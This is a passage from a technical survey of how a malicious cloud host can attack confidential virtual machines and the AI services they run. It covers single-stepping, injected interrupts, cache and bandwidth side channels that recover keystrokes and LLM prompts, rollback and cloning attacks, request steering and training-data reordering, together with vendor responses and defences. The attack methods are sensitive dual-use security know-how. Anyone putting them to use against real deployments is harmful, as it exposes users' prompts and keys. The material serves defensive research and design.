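Suppose a program works through a secret key bit by bit, executing five instructions for each 1 and two for each 0. The host can't read the key, but if it counts 5, 2, 5 and 5 instructions, it can infer that the key begins 1011.

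SGX-Step, a research tool from 2017, made this reliable on Intel's SGX. Intel responded with AEX-Notify, which runs a short piece of protective code whenever an interrupted program resumes. The code loads whatever the next instruction needs, so that the instruction finishes too quickly for an interrupt to catch it. *AEX-NStep* (Dutly, Groschupp and colleagues, 2025) showed that a host doesn't need perfect steps. In one benchmark, the attack advanced the program by a single instruction only 45% of the time, but averaging over many runs still exposed differences of a few instructions. A related technique recovered a private signing key from a program with AEX-Notify turned on.

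Intel built a countermeasure against single-stepping into TDX from the start. Whenever a guest stops, the TDX Module checks whether the guest has executed at least two instructions or run for at least 4,096 timer ticks. If neither is true, the module treats the stop as possible single-stepping and runs the guest for a random number of further instructions before the hypervisor regains control.

In *TDXdown*, Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth (2024) found a way around this check. The timer ticks at a constant rate, but the host can slow the processor, as the attacker did in the drone demonstration. A step that takes 1,000 ticks at full speed can take more than 4,096 when the processor runs at less than a quarter of that speed, so the check no longer treats it as suspicious. In a second technique, they counted the guest's instructions from traces that the module's protective steps left in the cache,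 the processor's small, fast memory. Using the two techniques, they recovered signing keys from OpenSSL and wolfSSL, two widely used encryption libraries.

Intel fixed the first flaw in version 1.5.06 of the module. In its announcement, *TDXDown* (2024), Intel rates the flaw's severity 2.5 out of 10 and puts the second technique outside the countermeasure's scope. The developers of both libraries changed their code.

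The fixed module counts instructions instead of relying on time. *TDXploit* (Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) defeated this version too. The module's random numbers depend on a state that all guests on a core share, so an attacker can use its own guests to predict them. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues), a broader study of side channels in TDX, reports that each step takes about 3.7 milliseconds with this method. A million instructions would take about an hour, so a simple time limit would expose the attack. Intel has announced plans to fix this flaw as well.

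AMD's processors have nothing like the TDX Module between the hypervisor and guest to run such a check. *SEV-Step* (2023), which introduced a single-stepping tool for AMD, reported no known countermeasures at the time. Secure TSC can now help a guest detect unusually frequent interrupts, as *TrEEStealer* (2026) points out, but it can't prevent them.

Single-stepping can help a host recover even a secret that changes every half minute. *CounterSEVeillance* (Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on software that checks six-digit one-time login codes in an SEV-SNP guest. The attack combined single-stepping with performance counters, which record events inside the processor, and needed 31.1 guesses on average to find a code, compared with about 500,000 for blind guessing. AMD has since given guests their own virtual performance counters, which block this attack where they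 are in use.

### Injected interrupts

A host can also send a guest an interrupt that should never have occurred. The guest's kernel then handles it as usual, which may change the data of whatever program was running. This can corrupt a result or expose a secret.

In 2024, Schlüter and colleagues at ETH Zurich published two attacks of this kind, Heckler and WeSee. Heckler exploited an old Linux mechanism that lets 32-bit programs request a service from the kernel by raising an interrupt. When the host injected this interrupt, the kernel acted as if the running program had made a request and wrote a return value into one of the program's registers. If that register held the result of a password check, the program could mistake a failed check for a successful one. The researchers bypassed authentication this way on SEV-SNP and TDX. On SEV-SNP, they also used injected interrupts to make statistics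 and text-analysis programs produce wrong results.

WeSee works only on AMD. When an SEV guest needs the hypervisor's help with an instruction, the processor raises an exception, and the guest's kernel copies the necessary values to and from the hypervisor. WeSee injects this exception when the guest needs no help, which makes the kernel copy out values it should keep private and accept values it didn't ask for. The researchers used this to extract encryption keys from a web server, change firewall rules and obtain full administrator access.

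Linux developers changed the kernel to recognise such false requests. SEV-SNP also has two optional modes that address the cause. With restricted injection, the hypervisor can raise only one kind of exception, a "doorbell" that prompts the guest to look up what happened and decide how to respond. With alternate injection, a more privileged layer inside the guest controls which interrupts the rest of the guest receives. AMD described both modes in its 2020 paper, four years before the attacks. They protect a customer only if the guest's operating system supports and enables them.

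Neither mode forces the hypervisor to deliver a genuine interrupt. The host can still withhold one, which may stall the guest.

### Cache and bandwidth limits

Cloud providers need to stop one customer's program from slowing down other customers' programs. Modern server processors therefore let the hypervisor monitor and limit how much cache a guest uses and how fast it exchanges data with main memory. AMD and Intel call these quality-of-service features.

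*A Systematic Look at Quality-of-Service Feature Effects on Side Channels* (Neela, Fiedler and colleagues, September 2026) tested all five such features against SEV-SNP guests on an AMD server. The bandwidth monitor, which counts data moving between cache and memory in units of only 64 bytes, was the most revealing. The host can read it without interrupting the guest.

In one test, a person typed 400 characters into an editor in a guest, at about seven keys a second. The host read the bandwidth monitor 100 times a second and treated each sudden rise as a keystroke. Keystroke timing can give clues to what someone is typing. In another test, the host tried to recognise which of 20 popular websites a guest had opened, with other websites mixed in.

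The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both missed events and false alarms and reaches 100% when there are none.

| Limit set by the host | Keystrokes | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 44.7% |
| Reduced cache | 96.1% | 66.4–77.2% |
| Lowest memory bandwidth | 76.5% | 72.1% |

Starving the guest of cache made both attacks more accurate because the guest had to fetch the same data from memory repeatedly. Starving it of bandwidth made the website attack more accurate but the keystroke attack less so. It also made the browser about ten times slower, which a user would notice. The smallest cache allocation only halved the browser's speed, and monitoring alone did not slow it.

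The experimental conditions favoured the attacker, because the group of cores was otherwise idle and the text editor stayed on one known core. But a malicious host can arrange much of this, since it decides which cores a guest uses and what else runs on them.

The team also measured memory traffic while a guest used an outdated RSA library to decrypt 1,000 valid and 1,000 malformed messages. On average, the traffic was visibly different for the two kinds. An attacker who can tell valid messages from malformed ones can decrypt a message without the key after thousands of attempts, but the team reported only the difference in averages, not a decrypted message.

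Neela and colleagues told AMD about their findings in August 2025. AMD replied publicly in *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* (2026), which places all the techniques outside the SEV-SNP threat model. AMD recommends that developers use constant-time algorithms, whose running time doesn't depend on secrets, and avoid secret-dependent memory accesses.

This advice is reasonable for an encryption library, which is small and has specialist developers, but much less useful for a text editor or a browser. One of the main attractions of confidential virtual machines is that customers can move existing software into them unchanged, and nobody wrote that software to hide its memory traffic from the machine it runs on.

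Neela and colleagues suggest making the monitors less precise, which would still leave providers enough information to share a machine fairly. They propose hardware changes for the limits, such as dividing the cache between guests when SEV is active, so that a hypervisor can't choose to share part of the cache with the guest it is targeting.

### False time and predictable randomness

A false time or predictable random numbers, which Reshetova and Bilbao give as examples of harmful but well-formed input, can undermine security checks without access to the guest's memory.

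Suppose an attacker has stolen the private key of a website whose certificate expired on 1 March. In April, a guest with the correct date would reject the certificate. If the host sets the guest's clock back to February, the guest accepts it and may send confidential data to the attacker. Setting the clock back can also make the guest accept an outdated statement that a certificate hasn't been revoked. Setting it forward makes valid certificates look expired, which only denies service.

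A host that controls a workload's clock can defeat rate limits by moving the clock forward. For example, a service might allow five guesses at an account's six-digit PIN every 15 minutes. Trying all million PINs would take 200,000 of these periods, or about 5.7 years. If the host moves the clock forward by 15 minutes after every five guesses, an attacker who can make 100 guesses a second can try them all in less than three hours.

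A guest can measure the 15 minutes with Secure TSC instead. For the date, it can send a trusted time server a request containing a random number and require a signed reply containing the same number. If the reply gives the time as T and the guest's own counter shows that the exchange took d seconds, the true time when the reply arrives is between T and T + d. The host can increase d by delaying the reply, but the guest can reject any reply that takes longer than, say, two seconds. The host can then still prevent the guest from learning the time, but can't mislead it by more than two seconds.

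Even with a correct clock, a guest can act on a check that has gone out of date. For example, a guest could check a certificate one minute before it expires, and the host could then pause the guest for a day. When the guest resumes, it would continue as if the check had just succeeded, unless its software checks again before using the connection.

Guests generate encryption keys from random numbers. An operating system often collects randomness from the timing of interrupts and devices, which the host controls here. If the host can narrow the starting value of a random number generator to a million possibilities, there are only a million keys to try, however long each key is. The processor has an instruction for producing random numbers, and since 2024 Linux has required confidential guests to use it when they start. If the instruction fails, the kernel stops instead of continuing with numbers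 that the host might know.

### Prompts recovered from memory accesses

The attacks on encryption keys and passwords would work against any confidential guest, including one that runs an AI model. Language models also give the host something new to observe, because the text of a prompt determines which parts of memory the software reads.

Before a model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into short pieces called tokens and looks up a number for each. This usually happens on the CPU, even if the model runs on a GPU. Each token has its own place in a table, so anyone who sees which places the tokenizer reads can work out the text.

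Hornetz and colleagues did this against a TDX guest. TDX lets the hypervisor temporarily block parts of a guest's memory in order to move them. When the guest tries to access a blocked page, it stops, which reveals the page to the hypervisor. Meta's Llama 3.2 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens spread over 2,175 pages, so knowing the page leaves about 59 candidate tokens. They then checked which 64-byte pieces of the page were in the cache, which usually left one or two candidates.

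They first had to find where the guest kept its table, which took about six hours and required sending their own prompts. After that, they could recover a user's prompt by observing it once. They tested 500 single-sentence questions on each of two models, using another language model to clean up the recovered text. With Llama 3.2, they recovered 287 questions perfectly, and the average similarity to the original was 91.5%. With Google's Gemma 3, they recovered 316 perfectly, and the average similarity was 94.2%. In a separate test on invented personal profiles, they recovered complete credit card details from 79.2% of the profiles with Llama and 93.6% with Gemma.

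A user would hardly notice the slowdown, since tokenizing a question under observation took an average of 62 milliseconds with Llama and 346 with Gemma. However, the test guest had only one processor core, and a busy server that tokenizes several prompts at once might be harder to observe.

Intel's response to the attack, *TDXRay* (2026), states that guest software can prevent it by following Intel's side-channel guidance. AMD's bulletin on the same research, also titled *TDXRay* (2026), lists four series of AMD server processors as affected but again calls the techniques known and out of scope.

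Until recently, following Intel's guidance slowed the workload substantially. The guest can hide its lookups with oblivious RAM, which keeps a table in a secret, shuffled order and mixes real reads with dummy ones. In a simple version, the guest must reshuffle a table of N entries after about √N lookups, or every 358 lookups for Llama 3.2's vocabulary. A more common version avoids stopping to reshuffle but does more work on every lookup. In *OTRO*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that this version made the tokenizer about 19 times slower and roughly tripled the wait for the first word of an answer.

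A tokenizer's tables never change, so in their own solution the guest keeps several copies, each shuffled differently, and reshuffles one while it uses the others. The GPU also starts on the first part of a prompt while the processor is still tokenizing the rest. On a TDX guest with an H100, the solution removed the extra wait for three of the four models they tested, at prompt lengths typical of real services. The host can still see how long a prompt is, but the service can hide the exact length by rounding it up to one of a few fixed sizes.

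### Prompts recovered from skipped neurons

Protecting the tokenizer isn't enough if the model's own memory accesses depend on the prompt. For any given token, many of a language model's neurons contribute nothing. Some software saves time by not reading their weights, so which weights it reads depends on the text.

Jo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SparSEEty*, blocked memory pages in the same way to see which neurons a model in a TDX guest was using. Each neuron is either used or not, so 15 neurons can in theory distinguish 2¹⁵, or 32,768, tokens. In practice, watching 100 neurons in the first layer was enough for all five models they tested. The researchers ran their own copy of the model to list likely next tokens, and chose the first one that would produce the observed pattern. They recovered prompts and answers almost word for word, with scores above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is a perfect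 match.

The attack slowed the model by only 3.7% to 7.2%, which is harder to notice than the 11% slowdown from a host that secretly withholds a tenth of the processor time. A small slowdown may therefore come from someone reading the prompts, not only from a host saving on hardware.

But this attack works under narrower conditions than the one on tokenizers. The attacker needs the weights of the model, or at least of the public model it derives from, and some of the model must run on the main processor with software that skips neurons. When the researchers assumed that the GPU handled the busiest half of the neurons, they could still recover text perfectly from three of the five models, but almost nothing from a fourth. To prevent the attack, a service can turn off the skipping and lose some speed, or encrypt the model file and rearrange its weights so that the host doesn't know which page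 belongs to which neuron.

### Packet sizes, GPUs and untested leaks

The host also carries the encrypted packets between the user and the model. Many services send an answer a few words at a time, so the size and timing of the packets depend on the text. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026) collects several studies of this. One, Whisper Leak, inferred the topic of a prompt from encrypted traffic. Another examined speculative decoding, which saves time by guessing several words ahead. The number of correct guesses depends on the text and affects the packets. Even when the models' answers varied from run to run, an observer could identify the right prompt 24% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the decoding method, compared with 2% by chance. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) extends such tests to identifying the model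 and the tasks that cooperating AI agents are doing.

These studies didn't target TEEs, but their results should apply to confidential services that send answers in the same way, because a TEE doesn't change the size of a packet after it leaves the guest. Padding packets to a fixed size and sending more words at once both reduce the leak.

| What the host observes | What researchers have recovered | Tested on a TEE? |
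|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer lookups | Prompts, most of them exactly | Yes, TDX |
| Skipped neurons | Prompts and answers, nearly word for word | Yes, TDX with the model on the processor |
| Packet sizes and timing | Topics, or a match from a known list of prompts | No, but likely to carry over |
| Traffic between processor and GPU | Activity and rough transfer sizes, no prompts | Yes, H100 |
| Choice of experts | No prompts from a confidential guest so far | Not systematically |

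For GPUs, the evidence is still indirect. Gu and colleagues timed 4,394 memory transfers by the H100's control processor. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, and only much larger ones, of around 4,096 bytes, were distinguishable. These timings are far too coarse to reveal individual words, and the transfers are separate from the CUDA traffic that carries prompts.

The last row of the table concerns mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. Jo and colleagues warn that the choice of experts depends on the input, much as the choice of neurons does. If a server keeps some experts in the main processor's memory, the host might be able to see which ones the server reads. The same may apply to the stored intermediate results that models reuse between words. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (May 2026) noted that nobody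 had systematically studied side channels from these stored results, attention or speculative decoding inside TEEs. A model that runs entirely in protected GPU memory gives the host much less to observe, but its tokenizer usually still runs on the main processor.

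## What can a host gain by restarting workloads or blocking some requests?

A host that restarts a workload can make it lose its record of what it has done. The processor protects a workload's memory only while the workload is running, so a restarted workload has to rebuild its state from a disk that the host controls. The host can also block only certain requests and leave most of a service running, which may push users towards a machine the host has compromised or a service with no protection.

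### Old files after a restart

In a rollback attack, the host gives a restarted workload an old copy of its own files. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the workload encrypted the old copy itself and the authentication tags still match. The host can't replay old memory pages or GPU messages to a running guest, because the processor or the receiver keeps track of what is current. *Securing Filesystems for Confidential Computing* (Giantsidi, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for disks. A running guest can keep check values in its protected memory and compare them with what the disk returns, but those values disappear when the guest stops.

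Suppose a service in a confidential virtual machine answers questions about private patient data. Each researcher may ask ten questions, and the service adds random noise to every answer so that nobody can tell whether a particular patient is in the data. It stores the number of questions asked in an encrypted file. A host with an accomplice among the researchers can get around the limit:

1. The host copies the disk while the count is 0.
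2. The accomplice asks nine questions, and the count rises to 9.
3. The host ends the guest, puts the old copy back and starts the guest again.
4. The guest passes attestation, reads a count of 0 and accepts nine more questions.

After 100 rounds, the accomplice has 900 answers. If the noise in each answer is independent, averaging n answers to the same question divides the noise's standard deviation by √n. A standard deviation of 10 patients shrinks to 3.3 after nine answers and to 0.33 after 900. The accomplice can then tell a count of 41 from a count of 42 fairly reliably, and the difference may be one identifiable person.

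Signal, the messaging app, depends on a count like this. It lets users back up their keys under a short PIN and stores the number of wrong guesses. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues, 2023) points out that a malicious provider could make a few guesses, crash the program, restore the old count and guess again. Signal has since built its own protection against rollback. Rollback can also let someone spend the same money twice. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an account holding 300, whose owner sends 100 to one person and 200 to another. If the host then restores the account's original state, the owner can spend the 300 again.

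A malicious restart may not look suspicious. Hartono, Brito and Fetzer (2024) note in *CRISP* that the systems that manage cloud software routinely and frequently restart services.

The host doesn't always need an old copy. If the service answers a question before saving the new count to disk, the host can crash it in between, and the new count is lost. *Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes this attack on a program that allows ten password attempts. The program has to force the new count onto the disk before it checks the password, and rollback protection can't help if it skips this step.

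### Two copies at once

The host can also start two copies of a workload from the same disk. Each copy of the research service would count to ten separately, so the accomplice would get 20 answers without a restart. This is a forking attack, because the service's history splits into two independent branches.

*The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examines 72 applications for Intel's SGX and identifies 14 that a host could exploit by running extra copies, not counting attacks that only deny service. SGX encrypts a program's saved data with a key that depends on the machine and the program, so every copy of the program on that machine can read the data. Three of the 14 applications had a counter that protected them against rollback. Another seven saved nothing to disk, so they had no old state to restore, but a host could still run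 two copies of the same application side by side. Databases were vulnerable most often, with nine of the 14 databases examined affected. A host could send one client's changes to one copy of a database and another client's reads to a second copy, so the second client would never see the changes.

The same team had earlier built CloneBuster, which detects whether a second copy of a program is running. Each copy fills a chosen part of the processor's cache and checks whether something else keeps pushing its data out, as a second copy would. CloneBuster reached an F1 score of up to 0.99 without special hardware or outside help. But a host that can divide the cache between programs could presumably prevent the copies from detecting each other.

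### Counters and groups of machines

The obvious defence against rollback is a counter that can only go up. Before saving its state, the workload increases the counter and stores the new value with the state. After a restart, it compares the stored value with the counter and rejects the state if they differ.

Intel provided such counters for SGX, but Matetic and colleagues found them slow and fragile. Incrementing a counter took 80 to 250 milliseconds, and the memory behind the counters wore out after about 1.05 million writes. A program that saved its state every 250 milliseconds would reach that limit in three days. A research service that answered ten questions from each of 200,000 users would need two million writes, almost twice that limit. Anyone who could open the machine could delete all the counters by removing a battery.

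Intel notes that its SGX development kit for Linux lacks the counter functions, and that some cloud providers instead use a trusted platform module (TPM), a separate security chip. Virtual machines often get a TPM simulated in software, and the host may be able to return it to an earlier state, as it can with the disk. *SvTPM* (2019) describes how restoring a virtual machine from a snapshot also restores its TPM, including the TPM's count of failed password attempts.

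Other designs store the latest state on several machines. In ROTE, a program that updates its state sends the new counter value to helper programs in TEEs on other machines, and after a restart it asks them for the value. Suppose the group has n machines, of which f may be under an attacker's control and u may be out of reach at any time. An update reaches at least n − u machines, and so does a later query, so at least n − 2u take part in both. At least one of these must be honest, which gives

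n = f + 2u + 1

as the smallest safe group. With one compromised machine and two out of reach, the group needs six. An update takes only one or two milliseconds on a local network.

Nimble's helpers, called endorsers, hold a fingerprint of each customer's latest state in protected memory. A workload requesting its latest state sends a fresh random number, and a majority of the endorsers must sign the fingerprint together with that number. The endorsers' code has no operation for going back to an earlier state, and any two majorities share at least one endorser, so an old fingerprint can't collect enough signatures.

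A helper that protects workloads against rollback can itself be rolled back if it saves its state to disk. *Chimera* (2026) gives the example of a machine that votes on a decision, goes back to an earlier state and votes again. Nimble avoids this by never restarting an endorser. A replacement joins as a new member and takes over the state only after a majority of the old endorsers have signed that state and erased their signing keys.

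Two later systems protect confidential virtual machines without changes to the customer's software. Rollbaccine copies every disk write by the guest to one or more backup machines, so the guest can both detect a rollback and repair the disk. ShieldFS, a filesystem built by Giantsidi and colleagues, registers only a short fingerprint of its contents with an outside group. The group prevents forking by accepting only one active session per filesystem, so a second copy of the guest can register only by ending the first copy's session.

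| Defence | What it stores outside the guest | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| SGX counter | A number on the same machine | 80–250 ms per update |
| ROTE | A number on several machines | 1–2 ms per update |
| Nimble | A fingerprint on several machines | Under 3.2 ms for most requests, or typically 30–40 ms per update with replicated cloud storage |
| Rollbaccine | A full copy of the disk | At most 19% in most tests, but 71% lower throughput for a mail server |
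| ShieldFS | A fingerprint on several machines | 0.68 ms per update; under 10% in most tests, but 1.7 times slower for a mail server |

The mail server is the worst case for both because it constantly forces small writes to disk. On confidential virtual machines, which had slower network connections, ShieldFS's forced writes were up to a further 2.5 times slower. A few milliseconds would add little to the response time of an AI service that updates a count once per question, since generating the answer usually takes much longer.

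These defences also hinder honest administrators. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, point out that companies sometimes need to restore an earlier state after a corrupted file or a bad configuration. Their system allows a rollback if a policy authorises it.

### Stalling the group

A host that can't roll back a protected workload can still halt it by stopping the machines that store its state. Suppose the research service relies on five Nimble endorsers and the provider disconnects three. The remaining two aren't a majority, so the service can't tell whether the count is 0 or 9 and has to refuse further questions to protect the patients.

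Angel and colleagues deliberately kept the trusted code small by leaving out any code that serves only to keep Nimble running, because a compromised provider "can trivially violate liveness anyway" by refusing to run the customer's program. Like the hardware, Nimble therefore does not protect against denial of service by the host.

The other systems stall in similar ways. By default, if any of Rollbaccine's machines fails, the system stops until someone replaces that machine. If a provider attacks all the machines at once, Rollbaccine still detects the rollback but can't recover. If ShieldFS's group is down, a running guest can keep working only as long as it doesn't need to force a write to disk, and no guest can open the filesystem after a crash. A host could also start a second genuine copy of the guest to end the first one's session, though it has simpler ways to interrupt a guest.

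If the three endorsers crash instead of losing their connection, their memory is gone and the group can never form a majority again. Angel and colleagues suggest that customers regularly save the endorsers' latest fingerprints somewhere they trust. After a crash, the customer can ask the provider for a newer version, check its signatures and start a new group from it. The provider can't carry out this recovery alone, but it can pressure the customer by causing the crash and then offering a genuine snapshot that is a day old. The customer then has to choose between a service that stays down and one that may have lost a day of changes. For the research service, a cautious owner could restore the data but treat every researcher's ten questions as used.

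A rollback does much less harm to a service that stores nothing about its users. In Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, each server on Apple's own chips creates new random encryption keys for its data volume at every restart and never saves them. After a restart, even the server that wrote the volume can't read an old copy of it.

### Steering users to a compromised machine

Blocking some requests can change who handles the rest. In *Denial of service or denial of security?*, Borisov, Danezis and colleagues (2007) showed that denial of service lowers anonymity in anonymity networks, which pass each message through several relays so that no single relay can link the sender to the recipient. Users have to resend blocked messages, and each new attempt gives the attacker another chance to attack.

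A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose each connection uses three randomly chosen relays, and an attacker who runs a fraction t of all relays can link the two ends if it has both the first and the last. Normally that happens with probability t². The attacker can instead make its relays break every connection that it can't link. The connections that survive are those where it holds both ends (t²) and those where all three relays are honest, (1 − t)³. The share of working connections it can link is then

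t² / (t² + (1 − t)³).

An attacker who controls 20% of the relays raises its share from 4% to 7.2%, and one who controls half of them raises it from 25% to 67%. Users see only some failed connections and try again.

An AI service that spreads requests over many machines has a similar weakness if an attacker has compromised a few of them, for example with a device on the memory bus. Suppose 10 of 1,000 machines are compromised but still pass attestation. A request sent to a random machine has a 1% chance of reaching a compromised one. If the attacker blocks 900 of the honest machines, 100 machines remain and the chance rises to 10%. Over 50 requests, a user's chance of reaching a compromised machine at least once rises from about 39% to more than 99%.

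Blocking 900 nodes would be hard to hide, since the other 100 would have to carry all the traffic. An attacker who can recognise one user's requests could attract less attention by dropping only those requests at every honest node. If the user's app keeps choosing new nodes at random until one answers, it will eventually reach a bad one, after 100 attempts on average. If it gives up after three attempts, the chance of reaching a bad node is about 3%. Limiting automatic retries therefore protects privacy, but the user gets an error message instead of an answer.

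If the attacker controls the load balancer, the program that assigns requests to nodes, it can send the chosen user to a bad node without blocking anything.

### Apple's request routing

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute so that an attacker who has compromised a few nodes can't direct a particular person's requests to them. It calls the method target diffusion, and it has several parts:

- **Hidden address.** Requests go through a relay run by another company, which removes the device's network address before they reach Apple.
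- **Anonymous permission.** Each request carries a single-use credential that shows it is legitimate without identifying the user.
- **Little description.** The load balancer sees only what it needs to find a suitable model.
- **Few recipients.** The load balancer proposes a small set of nodes, and the device encrypts the request so that only those nodes can read it.
- **Audits.** Outsiders can check the load balancer's choices statistically for signs of bias.

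An attacker would have to compromise both the relay and the load balancer to steer someone by network address, which is harder because a different company runs the relay. Briongos and colleagues found that the vulnerable applications included private search and video services that hide users behind a shared proxy in a TEE. If a host splits 1,000 users evenly over 100 copies of such a proxy, each user is hidden among only ten.

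Encrypting each request for only a small set of nodes limits how much one bad node can read. If a device encrypts a request for ten of 1,000 nodes, and 10 of the 1,000 are bad, the chance that at least one of the recipients is bad is 9.6%. A larger set would make it more likely that some node is free to answer, but also more likely that a bad node can decrypt the request. To read the request, a bad node must also receive it, either by chance or because the attacker controls the traffic.

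Target diffusion is much weaker against an attacker who doesn't care whose requests they get. If someone shuts down 900 honest nodes, an honest load balancer will choose from the remaining 100, and the chance that a set of ten includes a bad node rises to 67%. Auditors who checked only for bias among the available nodes would find nothing wrong, so they would also need to know how many nodes should be running. For the machines in Google's data centres, Apple keeps a cryptographically verifiable, append-only record of all the hardware in the service. This makes it harder to add a bad node secretly, but auditors can't tell from the record which machines are switched on.

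Rare requests may also get less protection. The load balancer has to know which model a request needs, so if only 20 nodes ran a particular model, blocking a few of them would matter much more than blocking a few in a larger pool.

None of this guarantees that the user gets an answer. The relay knows the device's network address and could drop every request from it. The user would then have no service, though dropping the requests wouldn't let the relay read them or choose who handles them.

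### Fallback to an unprotected service

Many programs switch to another service when the first one fails. If the second service has no comparable protection, the host can block a prompt it can't decrypt and thereby obtain it or expose it to someone else. Suppose the hospital's software tries a confidential service three times and then sends the patient's note to an ordinary one. The host can trigger the switch by dropping three requests, and if the same provider runs both services, it then receives the note in readable form.

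*IslandRun* (2025) describes a system that divides AI requests between a user's own devices, private servers and public clouds. Its threat model includes a compromised component that falsely reports that the user's device has run out of capacity, which makes the system send sensitive data to the cloud. The proposed defence gives each request a sensitivity s and each destination a privacy level P, and lets the system use a destination only if P ≥ s, however busy the others are. For example, a patient's note with a sensitivity of 0.9 could not go to a cloud service with a privacy level of 0.4.

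Many customers leave this decision to a gateway, a service that passes their requests to AI models from several companies. According to *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026), the gateway decides which failures justify a switch and which provider gets the request next. It usually decrypts the traffic, so its operator can read the prompts. The paper cites a study of 428 such gateways, which found that some inserted malicious code into the instructions that models send to other software. A hospital that has checked its main provider's attestation may therefore know little about where a note goes when that provider doesn't respond.

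If the software follows a fixed rule, a host that blocks requests only denies service. The software can wait, use a smaller model on the hospital's own computers, or report an error. But the rule doesn't bind the staff, and a doctor in a hurry may paste the note into an ordinary chatbot.

### Missing and reordered training data

A host can also interfere with what a model learns by choosing which stored data reaches it and when. Models usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model slightly after each small batch of examples. The method relies on the batches arriving in random order, so that the quirks of different batches tend to cancel out.

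*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov et al., 2021) showed that an attacker can seriously damage a model by reordering its training data, without changing any examples. The attack sorted the data by a model's current error on it, for example from smallest to largest. In one test, an image classifier that normally reached about 90% accuracy reached only about 11%, roughly the same as guessing among ten categories. The effect varied widely, and in some tests accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

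Encryption makes this attack harder in a confidential virtual machine, because the host can't see which examples would produce large errors. But the host may still know where each file came from. If 20 hospitals each supply 50 encrypted files, the host can withhold all 50 files supplied by one hospital and report disk errors. A training program that skips unreadable files will then finish normally, and the resulting model may work poorly for that hospital's patients.

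The guest can prevent this by checking its data against a signed list of every file's fingerprint. It should choose the order of reads itself, using a random number that the host doesn't know, and keep track of what it has used. In this example, three complete passes require 3,000 successful reads, and the job should stop if it can't complete them.

Training jobs regularly save the model and their position in the data so that they can resume after a failure. If a job stores the two separately, the host can restart it with a model saved after batch 4,000 and a position saved after batch 5,000, and the model won't be trained on the 1,000 batches in between. The job can avoid this by saving both in one authenticated record. The host could still supply an older record and undo some of the training, so the job should also register each record's fingerprint with a rollback-protection service such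 as Nimble.

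## What still holds for the customer when the host stops the workload?

When a host stops a confidential workload, the customer's data should stay secret, and results that have already arrived stay as reliable as before. The customer loses unfinished work and may lose access to anything on the provider's disks. How well these protections hold depends on where the keys are and whether the customer's software can recognise an incomplete result.

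The host might cut off a chat model's answer halfway when the hospital asks about a patient. It might end a company's overnight fine-tuning job (further training of an existing model on the company's own examples) before morning. The provider might also refuse to run a model whose owner keeps the encrypted weights on the provider's disks.

| | Chat answer | Fine-tuning job | Stored weights |
|---|---|---|---|
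| Stays secret | Prompt and answer | Examples and the partly trained model | The weights |
| Stays correct | The words received, as the start of an answer | The last complete checkpoint | The weights, if the guest can detect changes |
| Is lost | The rest of the answer | Work since that checkpoint | The service, and the model itself if no other copy or key exists |
| The host can go on withholding | Any new answer | The checkpoints and the GPUs | The file and the machines to run it |

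### Memory keys after a shutdown

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the keys that encrypt guest and GPU memory are stored in hardware slots that the hypervisor can't reach, and the hardware destroys them when the virtual machine is torn down or the GPU is reset. If the host copied the encrypted memory beforehand, nobody can decrypt the copy after that.

A normal shutdown clears the GPU's state. A host that cuts the power skips this step, so the customer relies on the hardware losing its keys and contents on its own.

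A shutdown doesn't undo earlier leaks, such as prompts recovered through side channels. Nor does it erase copies that have left the protected memory:

- **Crash dumps.** An operating system that crashes can save its memory to disk so that engineers can look for the cause. A dump made by the hypervisor contains only ciphertext for the guest's private memory. But the guest's own kernel sees that memory in readable form, so its dump may contain prompts and keys. The host can provoke a crash, so the customer should turn these dumps off or encrypt them.
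- **Logs and caches.** Microsoft warns that gateways, logs, traces, caches and scheduling data can sit outside the TEE. Ending the guest erases none of them. Apple's throwaway disk keys address a related risk. As IronCore Labs explains, if a programming error writes prompts to disk, the next restart makes them unreadable.
- **Keys held elsewhere.** Apple keeps the attested keys for its Google Cloud deployment in a separate confidential virtual machine, so ending the one that runs the model doesn't necessarily destroy them.

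Keys that survive a shutdown matter because the host may have recorded months of encrypted traffic. *Chunked Oblivious HTTP Messages* (Pauly and Thomson, 2026) describes a format for sending encrypted requests and answers through a relay in pieces. Anyone who later steals the decrypting server's private key can also read any traffic recorded while that key was in use. A customer should therefore ask how often a service changes its keys and whether it deletes the old ones.

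### A chat answer cut off midway

Suppose the model's answer is "Amoxicillin is safe for this patient if the allergy test is negative", and the host drops everything after "patient". Each encrypted piece the hospital received is genuine and passes its check, but the meaning has changed. To detect the cut, the client needs an end marker that the host can't forge.

The format described by Pauly and Thomson lets the client detect when an answer has been cut short. As with messages to the GPU, each piece decrypts only in its correct position. For the last piece, the sender also includes the word "final" in the data that the authentication tag covers. Suppose an answer has four pieces, and the host drops the fourth and relabels the third as the last. The client checks the third piece with the word "final" included, but the sender calculated its tag without that word, so decryption fails. If the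 host instead closes the connection after the third piece, the client never receives a valid final piece. In both cases, the client must treat the answer as incomplete.

The IESG approved the format as a proposed internet standard in February 2026 (*Protocol Action*, 2026). Some services use no such marker. Tinfoil, which runs AI models in TEEs, documents an encrypted format in which only the end of the HTTP stream marks the end of a message. A proxy that can end the stream cleanly could presumably make a shortened answer look complete. Many AI services put their own end marker inside the encrypted text, so a client that requires this marker can detect a shortened answer.

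OpenGradient's Python client collects and verifies the whole stream before handing over any of it. This is safe, but users wait longer for the first word.

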